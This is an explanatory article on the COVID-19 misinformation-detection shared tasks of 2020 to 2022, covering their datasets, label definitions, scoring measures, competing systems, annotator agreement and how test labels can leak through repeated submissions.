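# Shared Tasks on COVID-19 Misinformation Detection: Hidden Test Sets, F1 Scores and What the Rankings Show

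## Shared tasks and the COVID-19 competitions of 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, language technology researchers ran a series of competitions to classify posts and news articles about COVID-19. Teams built programs that labelled a text as fake or real, worth fact-checking, harmful, or supportive of a conspiracy theory. The organisers compared each program's answers with their own, which they had withheld from the teams, and published a ranking. Researchers call this kind of competition a shared task. All teams get the same problem and data, and the organisers score them by the same measure.

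The competitions responded to an infodemic, a flood of true and false information during an epidemic, which makes reliable guidance hard to find. The World Health Organization used the word for COVID-19 (Köhler, Shahi and colleagues, *Overview of the CLEF-2022 CheckThat! Lab*, 2022). There was too much information to read by hand. *WNUT-2020 Task 2* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of about 3.5 million English tweets a day about the disease. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (Shaar, Alam and colleagues, 2021) includes fake cures, panic, racism and mistrust of the authorities in the problem, as well as false news. This broad view helps to explain why several of the competitions covered harm or public interest as well as truth.

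The shared task format goes back to the Message Understanding Conferences, which the US Navy's research centre ran from 1987 to the late 1990s with money from the defence research agency DARPA. Participants received sample messages, at first naval reports and later news stories about terrorism in Latin America. They built systems that filled in a form with who had done what to whom, then ran them on messages they had not seen. To score the forms, the organisers borrowed two measures from research on document search. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's items that the system flags. In 1992 the organisers added the F-measure, which combines the two in a single figure. Its usual form, F1, is their harmonic mean, and most of the COVID-19 rankings are based on some version of it.

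### From call to ranking

Nguyen and colleagues documented WNUT-2020 Task 2, which was part of the Workshop on Noisy User-generated Text. They asked teams to decide whether an English tweet about COVID-19 was "informative", meaning that it reported suspected, confirmed or recovered cases, deaths, tests, or a patient's travel history. They hoped to supply case-tracking dashboards faster than official sources could. The annotators did not check whether a reported case was real.

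The organisers labelled 10,000 tweets and divided them into three sets. The label they settled on for each tweet is its gold label, which counts as the correct answer. The training set, from which a system learns, had 7,000 tweets. The development set, which some organisers call the validation set, had 1,000, and a team uses it to compare versions of its system and adjust the settings. The remaining 2,000 tweets formed the test set, which is used only for the final score. The organisers spread the tweets on which annotators had first disagreed across all three sets so that the hard cases would not be concentrated in one.

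In the development phase, 121 teams from 20 countries registered. Teams had the training and development sets with gold labels and could use them however they liked. The evaluation phase began with the release of the test tweets, unlabeled and mixed into a batch of 12,000. Each team ran its finished system on the whole batch and uploaded a file of predictions, called a run or submission, to CodaLab, a website that hosts competitions and computes the scores. Each team could submit two runs, and the better one counted.

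The organisers scored 55 teams. NutCracker and NLP_North shared the top F1 of 0.9096, and the last team had 0.5789. Forty-eight of the teams beat the organisers' baseline, a simple reference system that reached 0.7503. The scoring program failed on CXP949's file because the team had misnamed it, so the organisers rescored it by hand and it came 21st.

After a shared task, teams write system papers that describe what they built, and the organisers write an overview paper with the data, the scores and a summary of the methods. Of the 55 WNUT teams, 36 submitted a system paper and 34 of the papers appeared in the proceedings, so outsiders know little about the other teams' systems beyond their scores.

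Other organisers kept this cycle but changed the details. In NLP4IF 2021, a workshop on language processing for internet freedom, Shaar and colleagues also held back the gold labels of the development set. Teams competed on that set first, then had a few days to label the test set. The rules on repeated submissions also varied. For CONSTRAINT 2021, a workshop at the AI conference AAAI, Patwa, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2021) report in *Overview of CONSTRAINT 2021 Shared Tasks* that teams could submit five runs and that the best one counted. In its call, however, CONSTRAINT (2021) had announced that the last submission before the deadline would count, with no exceptions. In one 2022 task, Köhler and colleagues allowed up to 200 runs per team but scored only the last. Little money was at stake, at least at CONSTRAINT, where each award came with a discounted conference registration.

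### The main competitions

Besides WNUT, NLP4IF and CONSTRAINT, two recurring series took up COVID-19. CheckThat! is a yearly fact-checking lab at CLEF, the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum. Its organisers treat fact-checking as a pipeline: finding claims worth checking, seeing whether someone has already checked them, gathering evidence and reaching a verdict. The tasks below come from the beginning and end of this pipeline. *Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (Barrón-Cedeño, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) describes the first pandemic edition, *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (Nakov, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2021) describes the next, and *Overview of the CLEF-2022 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Identifying Relevant Claims* (Nakov, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2022 tweet tasks.

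MediaEval, a benchmarking series for multimedia research, ran a task called FakeNews every year from 2020 to 2022. It dealt with conspiracy theories, at first mainly the one that linked the virus to 5G phone masts. MediaEval announced the later editions in *FakeNews* (2021) and on its task page (2022).

| Year | Competition | Question | Languages | Test items | Teams that submitted | Official measure |
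|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WNUT-2020 Task 2 | Does the tweet report cases, deaths, tests or patients' travel? | English | 2,000 | 55 | F1 for "informative" |
| 2020 | CheckThat! Task 1 | Which tweets should a fact-checker take first? | English | 140 | 12 | Mean average precision |
| 2020 | MediaEval FakeNews, text part | Does the tweet spread a 5G conspiracy theory, another one, or none? | English | 3,230 | – | Matthews correlation |
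| 2021 | CONSTRAINT | Is the post fake or real? | English | 10,700 posts in all three sets together | 166 | Weighted F1 |
| 2021 | NLP4IF Task 1 | Seven yes/no questions, among them likely falsehood, harm and need for a fact-check | English, Arabic, Bulgarian | 418; 1,000; 357 | 10 | Mean of seven weighted F1 scores |
| 2021 | CheckThat! Task 1A | Which tweets should a fact-checker take first? | Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Spanish, Turkish | 3,568 (English: 350) | 15 (English: 10) | Mean average precision |
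| 2021 | CheckThat! Task 3A | Is the news article true, partially false, false or other? | English | 354 | 25 | Macro F1 |
| 2021 | MediaEval FakeNews | Does the tweet promote a conspiracy theory or only discuss it? | English | – | – | Matthews correlation |
| 2022 | CheckThat! Task 1A | Is the tweet worth fact-checking? | Arabic, Bulgarian, Dutch, English, Spanish, Turkish | 6,930 (English: 149) | 18 (English: 13) | F1 for "yes" |
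| 2022 | CheckThat! Task 3 | Is the article's main claim true, partially false, false or other? | English; German | 612; 586 | 25; 8 | Macro F1 |
| 2022 | MediaEval FakeNews | As in 2021, and which users post such theories? | English | – | – | Matthews correlation |

Dashes in the table mark figures absent from the MediaEval task pages and the two team papers named below. The table also includes data unrelated to COVID-19. The English tweets in CheckThat! concern COVID-19, but its 2021 Arabic test tweets dealt with Gulf diplomacy and the riot at the US Capitol, and its news articles covered climate, crime and elections.

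Organisers often quote the number of teams that registered, but far fewer submit. At CheckThat! 2020, 67 teams registered and 23 submitted runs. In 2021, 132 registered, and 15, 5 and 25 teams submitted to the three tasks. *Overview of the CLEF–2022 CheckThat! Lab on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (Nakov, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2022) reports 137 registrations, 37% of which led to participation. CONSTRAINT's figure of 166 counts teams that submitted, so it should be compared with the 55 teams that submitted to WNUT, not the 121 that registered. Some teams may have quit after poor results on the development set, which would make the published field look stronger than the original one, but the counts alone are not enough to tell.

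Even fewer teams wrote papers describing their systems. CONSTRAINT's English task and its Hindi sister task drew 166 and 44 submissions, but Patwa and colleagues received only 52 system papers for the two tasks combined. Even the top teams for Bulgarian at NLP4IF 2021 and at CheckThat! that summer did not write one.

Besides F1 scores, the table reports mean average precision and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Mean average precision suits tasks where a system ranks tweets for a fact-checker who reads from the top. The average precision of a list is the average of the precision values at each check-worthy tweet, counting only the tweets up to that point. If the check-worthy tweets are ranked 1, 2 and 4, these values are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. Where a task has several topics, mean average precision is the mean over their lists. The Matthews correlation coefficient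 is the correlation between predicted and gold labels, and is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for guessing. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the separate classes equally, while weighted F1 weights them by class size.

Scores in different rows are not comparable, and sometimes neither are scores from the same task in successive years. The best English system for identifying check-worthy tweets had a mean average precision of 0.806 in 2020 and 0.224 in 2021. Much of the drop is probably because check-worthy tweets were rarer in the 2021 test set. In 2020, 60 of the 140 test tweets were check-worthy, so a random order would have scored around 0.43. In the 2021 results of Nakov and colleagues, the values of a secondary score whose denominator is the number of check-worthy tweets are all multiples of 1/19, which fits 19 check-worthy tweets among 350, or about 5%. The organisers' simple baseline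 fell even more steeply than the best system, from 0.579 to 0.052.

MediaEval 2020 had one part on the text of tweets and another on the network of accounts around each tweet, as the team DCSE_UETP explains in *Fake News Detection in Social Media using Graph Neural Networks* (2020). Teams may not all have faced the same test, because they had to download the tweets from Twitter themselves. A team from TIB, a German research library, noted in *TIB's Visual Analytics Group at MediaEval '20* (2021) that 308 of the 3,230 test tweets, almost one in ten, were invalid or gone by the time of evaluation. The following year MediaEval gave teams the full texts.

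### The systems that competed

The simplest serious entries classify posts by their word counts. Usually, a program turns each post into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. The number for a word is its count in the post times log(N/n), where N is the number of posts and n is the number of posts that contain the word. This method, called TF-IDF, brings the numbers for common words like "the" close to zero and makes rarer words like "bleach" count for more. A linear classifier then learns one weight per word, multiplies each number by its weight, and labels the post fake if the sum passes a threshold. A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that chooses weights to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes in the training set, with some allowance for posts on the wrong side.

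Such a program ignores word order, so it treats "Masks work, vaccines don't" and "vaccines work, masks don't" as the same post. Even so, Patwa and colleagues' baseline SVM reached a weighted F1 of about 93% at CONSTRAINT, where the winner scored 98.69%. Fifty-two of the 166 teams did not beat the baseline. WNUT's baseline, fastText, is a closely related method that learns a short list of numbers for each word and averages them over the post.

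Most of the teams near the top used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or one of its variants. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words that have been hidden in a huge amount of ordinary text, using the words on both sides. This teaches it a good deal about grammar and meaning, and it learns to represent the same word differently in different sentences. In fine-tuning, a team adds a small classification layer on top and continues the training on its few thousand labelled posts. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with longer pre-training on more text, and AraBERT and BERTurk are BERT models for Arabic and Turkish.

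BERT was trained before the pandemic, so its training data did not include the word "COVID-19". COVID-Twitter-BERT (CT-BERT) is the large version of BERT, further pre-trained on 22.5 million tweets about the disease to fill this gap. All of the top six teams at WNUT used CT-BERT, which Nguyen and colleagues say is why the six scores were so close. The winner at CONSTRAINT, g2tmn, also used it. In the English check-worthiness task of 2020, however, a team using CT-BERT came fourth, and the winner used plain RoBERTa.

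The winner at CONSTRAINT combined three CT-BERT models. A group of models whose predictions are combined is called an ensemble, and the simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. Suppose three models each get 10% of the posts wrong, and their mistakes are independent of each other. At least two of them are wrong on the same post only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), so the majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of posts. In practice the gain is much smaller, because models with the same pre-training and the same labelled posts tend to make the same mistakes. Teams therefore tried to make their models differ. TOKOFOU, the English winner at NLP4IF, combined six models by majority vote, some pre-trained on tweets or COVID-19 text and others fine-tuned for hate speech or sarcasm. At WNUT, 61% of the teams used ensembles, including seven of the top ten, but NLP_North shared first place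 without one.

Long texts were harder for these models. BERT accepts only a limited length of text at a time, and the news articles in CheckThat! 2021 Task 3A were much longer, so most teams had to choose which part to keep. A team using word features and standard classifiers came second in that task, ahead of every BERT system except NoFake, which was also trained on extra material from fact-checking sites.

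By 2022 teams had begun to use larger models. One team fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, only on English tweets and came third in English check-worthiness. The same model scored below random guessing in Arabic and Bulgarian. Another team, NUS-IDS, trained a single multilingual model, mT5, on several languages at once. Nakov and colleagues ranked the team first in Arabic, Bulgarian, Dutch and Spanish, and eighth in English.

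How good these systems look depends heavily on the baseline they are compared with, and organisers chose very different baselines. In the 2022 check-worthiness task, the baseline was random guessing, and all 13 teams in the English track beat it. In that year's news task, Köhler and colleagues used a fine-tuned BERT as the baseline, which scored a macro F1 of 0.312. Only four of the 25 teams in the English track did better, and the best scored 0.339.

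At NLP4IF, a baseline that always predicts the most common class had a mean score of 0.830 in English, against 0.897 for the winner, and two of the eight teams scored below it. On the question of whether a tweet would interest the general public, the baseline scored 1.000. That is only possible if all 418 English test tweets had the same gold label, so a trained system could at best match the baseline on that question, and none of the eight teams did.

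## What the labels mean and how the posts were collected

The organisers of these competitions asked different questions, though people often group the competitions together as misinformation detection. Only the labels in CONSTRAINT and CheckThat! Task 3 show whether a text was judged true, and the organisers of the two tasks reached those judgements in very different ways.

### Five different questions

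CONSTRAINT's two labels are "real" and "fake". *Fighting an Infodemic* (Patwa, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), which describes the dataset, defines a real post as a tweet from a verified source with useful information about COVID-19. A fake post is a tweet, post or article that makes a claim about COVID-19 which someone has checked and found untrue. Only the "fake" definition requires a check of the claim, so a mistaken figure from a health ministry would probably count as real. A true remark by an ordinary user fits neither definition.

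At WNUT, a tweet that mentioned cases, tests or travel had to meet further conditions, set by Nguyen and colleagues, to count as "informative". Rumours and predictions were excluded, and quantities had to be specific, such as "two new cases". A bare percentage was not enough, but "120 coronavirus tests done so far, 40% tested positive" qualified because a reader can work out the number. One of their examples of an uninformative tweet is about Indonesia freeing 18,000 inmates as it recorded Asia's highest death toll behind China, presumably because the tweet never gives the toll.

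The NLP4IF labels are answers to seven yes/no questions about each tweet. Shaar and colleagues took the questions from an annotation scheme in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020).

| Question | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| 1. Verifiable claim | The tweet states something as fact, and someone could check it |
| 2. False information | The tweet appears to contain false information |
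| 3. Public interest | The claim could affect or interest the general public |
| 4. Harm | The tweet could hurt society, a person, a company or a product |
| 5. Need for a fact-check | A professional fact-checker should verify the claim |
| 6. Harm to society | The tweet could, for example, spread panic, hatred, conspiracy theories or bad cures |
| 7. Government attention | Officials should see the tweet, for example because it blames them, calls for action or asks an important question |

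The second question uses the word "appears", so a "yes" means that the tweet looked false to a careful reader. Annotators judged the tweet by its style, its metadata and the credibility of any sources it cited, without checking the claim. In Alam and colleagues' version, they saw the tweet as Twitter displayed it, so a link to a reputable newspaper could make a claim look more believable.

The yes/no labels also leave out some of the annotators' doubt. Alam and colleagues originally used a five-point scale for this question, with "not sure" in the middle. In their pilot, 305 English tweets contained a verifiable claim, and the annotators were unsure about 45 of them. The yes/no version of the pilot data omits those 45, leaving 223 tweets marked "no" and 37 marked "yes". Shaar and colleagues used only yes/no labels. If they produced them in the same way, the data given to the systems did not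 include the tweets that annotators found hardest to judge.

The fifth question is nearly the same as the one in CheckThat! Task 1. The two competitions may have shared data, because their 2021 Bulgarian datasets are the same size, with 3,000 training tweets, 350 development tweets and 357 test tweets.

MediaEval asked teams to identify an author's stance towards conspiracy theories, mainly ones in which governments or others do something sinister, such as spreading the virus on purpose or hiding some function in the vaccines. According to *Fake News Detection in Social Media using Graph Neural Networks*, one of the 5G theories in the 2020 task was that 5G weakens the immune system and so caused the pandemic. From 2021, teams had a list of named theories and had to decide whether a tweet supported or only discussed each one. *ConspEmoLLM* (2024), which trains a language model on similar tasks,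 uses twelve theories and the labels "unrelated", "related" and "conspiracy". A tweet debunking a theory would be "related", but it mentions the same things as a tweet promoting the theory, so keywords alone are not much help in telling the two apart.

MediaEval's organisers collected tweets by searching first for words about the virus and then for words about the theories. The 2022 collection ran from January 2020 to April 2022. Students and researchers labelled overlapping portions of the tweets, and a separate team checked the results.

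CheckThat! Task 3 gave each news article one of four verdicts. Köhler and colleagues define them for 2022 as follows:

- False: the article's main claim is untrue.
- Partially false: the main claim mixes true and false information.
- True: the main elements of the claim are demonstrably true.
- Other: there is too little evidence for any of these verdicts, as with disputed or unproven claims.

The organisers based the labels on fact-checkers' verdicts rather than judging the articles themselves. They followed links from reports on fact-checking websites to the articles under review, then converted each site's verdict into one of the four labels. "Pants on fire", the worst rating on the American site PolitiFact, became "false", while "half true", "barely true" and "misleading" all became "partially false".

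The translation is awkward for at least one rating, "mostly true", which Köhler and colleagues also put under "partially false". *FakeCovid* (2020), a dataset of fact-checked COVID-19 articles, gives the fact-checking site Snopes' definition of "mostly true": the primary elements are demonstrably true, with minor errors or omissions. That is almost word for word the lab's definition of "true", so an article with this rating fits the definition of "true" but is labelled "partially false".

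To get more true articles in 2022, the organisers also took some from the sources that fact-checkers had cited as evidence, reasoning that a fact-checker who cites an article must consider it reliable. They labelled these articles "true" although no fact-checker had given a verdict on them.

### Building the CONSTRAINT dataset

The 10,700 English posts came from two searches. Patwa and colleagues collected the fake posts through fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact, Snopes and the Indian site Boomlive, and through search tools that cover many such sites. The false claims had appeared in tweets, Facebook and Instagram posts, news pieces, press releases and public statements. The researchers compared the posts with the original documents.

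The tweets in the real class came from 14 official or verified sources, including the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Indian Council of Medical Research. A person read each tweet and marked it as real if it contained useful information, such as figures, dates, government policies or news of vaccine progress. This step removed greetings and slogans but did not check facts, so the label depends on trust in the source.

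The dataset had 5,600 real and 5,100 fake posts. Patwa and colleagues put 60% in the training set and 20% each in the development and test sets, with the same ratio of real to fake posts in all three. The test set therefore had 1,120 real and 1,020 fake posts.

The real and fake posts differ in length and vocabulary, which have little to do with truth. Real posts average 32 words and fake ones 22. Apart from very common words, the most frequent words in the real posts include "cases", "tests", "total", "confirmed" and "states", as one would expect from health agencies' daily bulletins, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise a bulletin. The fake posts' list includes "trump", "says" and "video".

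This follows from how the posts were chosen and would have been hard to avoid with these sources. Official accounts post few claims that fact-checkers have refuted, and fact-checking sites mostly write about claims that turn out to be wrong. A harder dataset would have needed true posts from the same kinds of users who posted the false ones, and someone would have had to check that those posts were true.

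### Building the WNUT dataset

Nguyen and colleagues drew both classes from one pool. From March to June 2020 they collected English tweets that contained at least one of ten keywords, such as "coronavirus" or "covid19". They dropped retweets, tweets of fewer than ten words, and copies that differed only in capitalization, hashtags or user names. Because they did not plan to check facts, they also dropped tweets from users with fewer than 500 followers, hoping to reduce the amount of fake news. They call the assumption behind this filter "rather strong" and acknowledge that some accounts with many followers also spread misinformation. About 23 million tweets remained.

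Most of these were useless for the task, so the organisers kept only tweets with words like "confirm", "positive", "death", "test" or "travel history". They then removed near-duplicates, using a cut-off of 0.7 on a similarity score based on shared words. Under the usual formula, two tweets of 20 different words each reach this cut-off if they share 14. Without this step, hundreds of slightly reworded reports of the same case could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

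In the first phase of labelling, three annotators independently labelled 2,000 randomly chosen tweets, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and improved the guidelines. The organisers trained a fastText classifier on these tweets and used it to estimate the probability that each other tweet in the pool was informative. For the second phase, they drew 3,000 tweets with a probability below 0.3, 2,000 between 0.3 and 0.7, and 3,000 at 0.7 or above, to include easy and hard examples of both classes. The same three annotators labelled these tweets.

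The final 10,000 tweets are 47% informative because of how they were selected. Nguyen and colleagues say that most COVID-19 tweets on Twitter are uninformative. The sampling may also have made the task harder for fastText, which later became the official baseline, because a quarter of the second batch consists of tweets that fastText was unsure about. If such tweets make up less than a quarter of the pool, the baseline's F1 of 0.75 understates how well it would do on a random sample from the pool.

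Unlike the classes at CONSTRAINT, the informative and uninformative tweets passed the same filters, so both mention deaths and tests. A classifier has to separate them by what they report about these topics.

### How far annotators agreed

Nguyen and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa to check whether the guidelines were clear enough. Kappa compares the annotators' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The formula is (P − E) / (1 − E), where P is the share of annotator pairs, counted across all tweets, who chose the same label. E is the share expected if the annotators had chosen at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

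Kappa was 0.797 in the first phase and 0.818 in the second. With two labels that are about equally common, the agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A kappa of 0.818 then gives an observed agreement, P, of 0.5 + 0.818 × 0.5, or about 0.91, so a pair of annotators agreed on about 91% of the tweets. When three people choose between two labels and don't all agree, one differs from the other two, so two of the three pairs disagree. The annotators were therefore split on about 14% of the tweets (0.09 × 3/2), or roughly 1,100 of the 8,000.

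These figures also show how the systems compare with a single annotator. Split tweets got their gold label through discussion. If the majority always prevailed, the average annotator's first answer matched the gold label on about 95% of the tweets. If the minority always did, it matched on about 91%. NutCracker, one of the two joint winners, matched the gold label on 91.5% of the test tweets, so the best system was about as accurate as a single annotator, or a little worse.

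Researchers often describe kappa using a conventional scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". WNUT moved up a category between the two phases although its kappa rose by only 0.021, so the numbers are more useful than the categories.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If annotators answer "no" for 90% of the tweets, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the 91% agreement that gave a kappa of 0.82 at WNUT gives only 0.5. In the pilot for the NLP4IF questions, Alam and colleagues report a kappa above 0.9 on whether a tweet contains a verifiable claim and about 0.8 on whether it needs a fact-check, but only around 0.4 to 0.5 on the other five questions, including the one about false information. Lopsided answers may explain some of that gap, but people plausibly also disagree more about whether a tweet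 looks false than about whether it makes a claim. Alam and colleagues call the question about false information subjective and recommend several annotators per tweet.

Patwa and colleagues give no agreement figure for CONSTRAINT. Even a high figure would not show that the labels were correct, since kappa only measures consistency between annotators. For example, three annotators at WNUT could all agree that a tweet reports two new cases when there were none.

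### Hard cases

The posts labelled fake include satire, which is false on purpose and meant to be recognised as such. One example in Patwa and colleagues' overview of the competition is a post in which Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, recommends painting the gums of COVID-19 carriers purple and giving them a laxative. The winning team, Glazkova, Glazkov and Trifonov (2020), show another in *g2tmn at Constraint@AAAI2021*, a joke headline about a politically correct woman who almost uses the pandemic as an excuse not to reuse a plastic bag.

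Fact-checkers do not treat jokes and satire uniformly. In March 2020 PolitiFact rated a picture of a man in a "government issue Saint Laurent hazardous materials suit" as false, although it came from a self-described parody account (O'Rourke, 2020, *Photo of a Florida 'intern' in hazmat suit due to coronavirus*). That July, Snopes reviewed a New Yorker piece in which Vice President Mike Pence takes Donald Trump's coronavirus tests for him, and described it as content labelled satire (*Is Pence Taking Trump's Coronavirus Tests for Him?*, 2020). A dataset built from both sites can therefore contain the same kind of joke under two labels. The NLP4IF scheme explicitly classed jokes as not harmful to society and not in need of a fact-check.

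True reports about false claims are a more serious problem, because they include corrections. Patwa and colleagues list "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy due to COVID-19" as an example of a fake post, and give its source as fact-checking. The sentence is a fact-checker's accurate description of a hoax, so a system that labels it fake matches the gold label but misclassifies a true statement. On a real platform, such a system would flag people who correct false rumours.

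Another post labelled "fake" is true. Glazkova and colleagues include the headline "Obama Calls Trump's Coronavirus Response A Chaotic Disaster" among their samples. Barack Obama did say this in a call with former members of his administration, as Freking (2020) reported for the Associated Press in *Obama lashes out at Trump in call with supporters*. PolitiFact, one of CONSTRAINT's sources, confirmed the quotation two days later in Greenberg's *Obama isn't the first ex-president to speak ill of his successor* (2020). That fact-check has the verdict "False", but the verdict is about a different claim, that no ex-president had ever criticised his successor before. Someone collecting posts may have applied it to the wrong sentence, but that is a guess.

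Other researchers gave these cases their own categories. *MMCoVaR* (2021) lists the 17 categories in *CMU-MisCov19*, a collection of 4,573 tweets. They include separate categories for satire, corrections, and tweets that are ambiguous or difficult to classify. Having so many categories leaves fewer examples of each and gives annotators more borderline decisions.

The status of some claims also changed over time. MediaEval notes that many details about the virus were unknown at the start of the pandemic. One of CONSTRAINT's real posts reports "growing evidence" that people can spread the disease before they have symptoms. The label fits the wording, but a few months earlier the same claim without the hedge would have been hard to classify. CONSTRAINT has no label for unsettled claims. In CheckThat! Task 3 such a claim would be "other", and if later evidence settled it, the right label would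 change even though the text stayed the same. WNUT mostly avoids this problem because its labels depend only on what a tweet reports, so a suspected case counts as informative even if the patient later tests negative.

Simple numbers go out of date even faster. Another post labeled real in the CONSTRAINT data gives the CDC's current count of deaths as 99,031. That figure can only have been right for a short time, and the same post a month later would have been wrong. A classifier that is given the text but not the date cannot tell the two posts apart.

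These examples come from small samples that the organisers and the winning team chose to print, so they do not show how many of the 10,700 posts have similar problems. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) collected 75 datasets and assessed the quality of 45. It found that most datasets in the literature suffer from examples that are ambiguous or otherwise impossible to judge as true or false.

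### Why scores from different tasks are not comparable

The best scores were about 0.99 at CONSTRAINT, 0.91 at WNUT and 0.90 for English at NLP4IF. In the results of Nakov and colleagues, 22 of the 25 teams in CheckThat! 2021 Task 3A had a macro F1 below 0.5. All four competitions took place within about a year, and BERT and related models were popular in each. The difference in scores does not show that the CheckThat! teams were worse, or that detecting fake tweets was a solved problem and detecting fake articles was not.

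One reason is that a program that always gives the same answer can score very differently depending on the measure and the balance of classes. The table shows this baseline score for each task, and the share of the gap between it and a perfect 1 that the best team closed. The formula for this share has the same form as kappa.

| Task | Best score | Score for a fixed answer | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
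| CONSTRAINT | 0.987 | 0.360 (always "real") | 98% |
| WNUT | 0.910 | 0.641 (always "informative") | 75% |
| NLP4IF, English | 0.897 | 0.830 (commonest answer to each question) | 39% |
| CheckThat! 2021 Task 3A, first place | 0.838 | 0.119 (always "false") | 82% |
| CheckThat! 2021 Task 3A, second place | 0.514 | 0.119 (always "false") | 45% |

By this rough measure, the runner-up in Task 3A did better with a score of 0.514 than the NLP4IF winner did with 0.897. The last column is not a fair common scale either, since the final few points may be much harder to gain in one task than in another, but it shows that the raw scores are a poor guide to difficulty. The winning score in Task 3A is also a special case, because NoFake's extra training material came from the same kind of site as the gold labels.

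CONSTRAINT and WNUT can be compared more closely because both had two classes of nearly equal size and 6,000 to 7,000 training posts, and a winning team at each used an ensemble that included CT-BERT. Accuracy, the share of posts classified correctly, is therefore roughly comparable between them. The top CONSTRAINT team misclassified 1.3% of the test posts, and NutCracker at WNUT misclassified 8.5%. The word-based baselines misclassified 6.7% and 22.9%, respectively. Most of the difference probably comes from the data, since CONSTRAINT took its two classes from different sources while WNUT took both from the same pool.

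Scores also depend on the question teams must answer, even when the posts are the same. In CONSTRAINT's sister task, which used Hindi posts, teams first had to separate hostile posts from harmless ones. They then had to label each hostile post as fake news, hate speech, offensive or defamatory, with more than one label allowed. The team Zeus, which used an ensemble of five BERT models, had a weighted F1 of 96% on the first question. Its weighted F1 of 64% on the second was the best of any team.

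Task 3A was difficult because it had four classes, only 900 training articles, and texts too long for most of the models. The share of false articles also fell from 52% in the training set to 31% in the test set. The way the organisers found the true articles may have mattered just as much. In 2021 all of the articles came from fact-checking sites, so a true article was one that had looked doubtful enough for someone to check. The runner-up's F1 was 0.615 for false articles and 0.321 for true ones. CONSTRAINT did not test systems on true posts of this kind, because its true posts came from health agencies and other official accounts.

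Finally, some labels can't be determined from the text alone. A reader can tell from a tweet whether it mentions two new cases, but whether an article's main claim is true depends on facts that the article may leave out or get wrong. The Task 3A teams received only the title and the text, so a low score on that task may partly reflect how little an article's wording reveals about its truth.

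## Hidden test sets and how information about them leaks

A test score estimates how a system would do on posts that nobody has labelled yet. CONSTRAINT's organisers could only count mistakes on 2,140 posts, and that count is a fair guide to other posts of the same kind only if no choice in building the system depended on the test labels. A program that stored the 2,140 posts with their labels would score 100% and be useless on everything else. The distortion is smaller, but still present, when a team strips out hashtags because this raises its test score, since the choice partly fits the system to the quirks of those posts.

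Teams get a development set so that they can choose between versions of their system. Glazkova and colleagues compared eleven combinations of model, text cleaning and extra data on CONSTRAINT's validation posts and built their entry on the best one, which had an F1 of 98.42% for the fake class. That score is probably slightly too high as an estimate of performance on new posts, because they used it to pick the combination. The test score does not have this problem, because the test labels played no part in the choice.

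Organisers can hide only the labels or the posts too. If they hide only the labels, teams can still read the test posts and label them by hand or look them up. At CONSTRAINT, looking them up would often have worked, because the fake posts came from public fact-checking sites. To hide the posts too, organisers have to collect each team's program and run it themselves. WNUT, CONSTRAINT and NLP4IF all sent out the texts and collected files of predictions.

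Hiding the test labels does not show whether a system copes with newer claims if the test posts come from the same weeks as the training posts. CONSTRAINT drew both sets from the same collection, so a rumour or an official account could appear in both. *Two Stage Transformer Model for COVID-19 Fake News Detection and Fact Checking* (2020) instead trained on older fact-checks and tested on those from 18 May to 1 July 2020. Splitting by date in this way shows how a system handles newer claims, even if the labels are public.

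### How the competitions protected their tests

WNUT came closest to hiding the posts, by mixing its 2,000 test tweets into a batch of 12,000. Nguyen and colleagues say this was done for fairness among participants. A team that wanted to label the test set by hand would have had to read all 12,000 tweets, because it couldn't tell which ones would be scored.

CONSTRAINT released its test posts without mixing in unscored posts and allowed five submissions, compared with two at WNUT. The test phase of its Hindi sister task ran from 1 to 11 December 2020, according to CodaLab's *Constraint@AAAI2021* page.

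The development-set ranking that Shaar and colleagues ran at NLP4IF also gave some protection, because teams that tuned their systems to it were using posts that did not count toward the final ranking. But the English development set had only 53 tweets, so a single tweet changed accuracy on any of the seven questions by almost two percentage points. The few days allowed for the test set gave teams little time to build a system, but one person could probably label the 418 English tweets by hand in that time.

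A cap on submissions matters most when teams see a score after each one. The organisers of a 2017 stance detection contest on CodaLab allowed six submissions but hid the leaderboard positions, stating that they wanted to stop teams from fitting to the test set. In CodaLab's *COVID-19 Retweet Prediction Challenge Forum* (2020), the organisers told participants that they had ten test submissions a day, although the competition's terms allowed only ten in total. One participant objected that the daily limit would make the result a matter of luck with random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training.

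### Learning the labels from the scores

Suppose a test has ten posts and a team's first submission gets seven right. The team changes its answer to post 1 and resubmits. The score rises to eight if the first answer was wrong and falls to six if it was right, so the team now knows the label of post 1. Ten such changes reveal all ten labels, and the next submission can score 100% without any improvement in the classifier. Changing several answers at once can be quicker. If the team changes three and the score rises by three, it has learned three labels from one submission.

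At CONSTRAINT, testing one post at a time would have taken more than 2,000 submissions, and each team had five. Even five could still have helped a team, because the top scores were so close that one correctly guessed label was enough to change the ranking. Based on the accuracies Patwa and colleagues report, the winner made 28 mistakes, the runner-up 29 and the third team 30.

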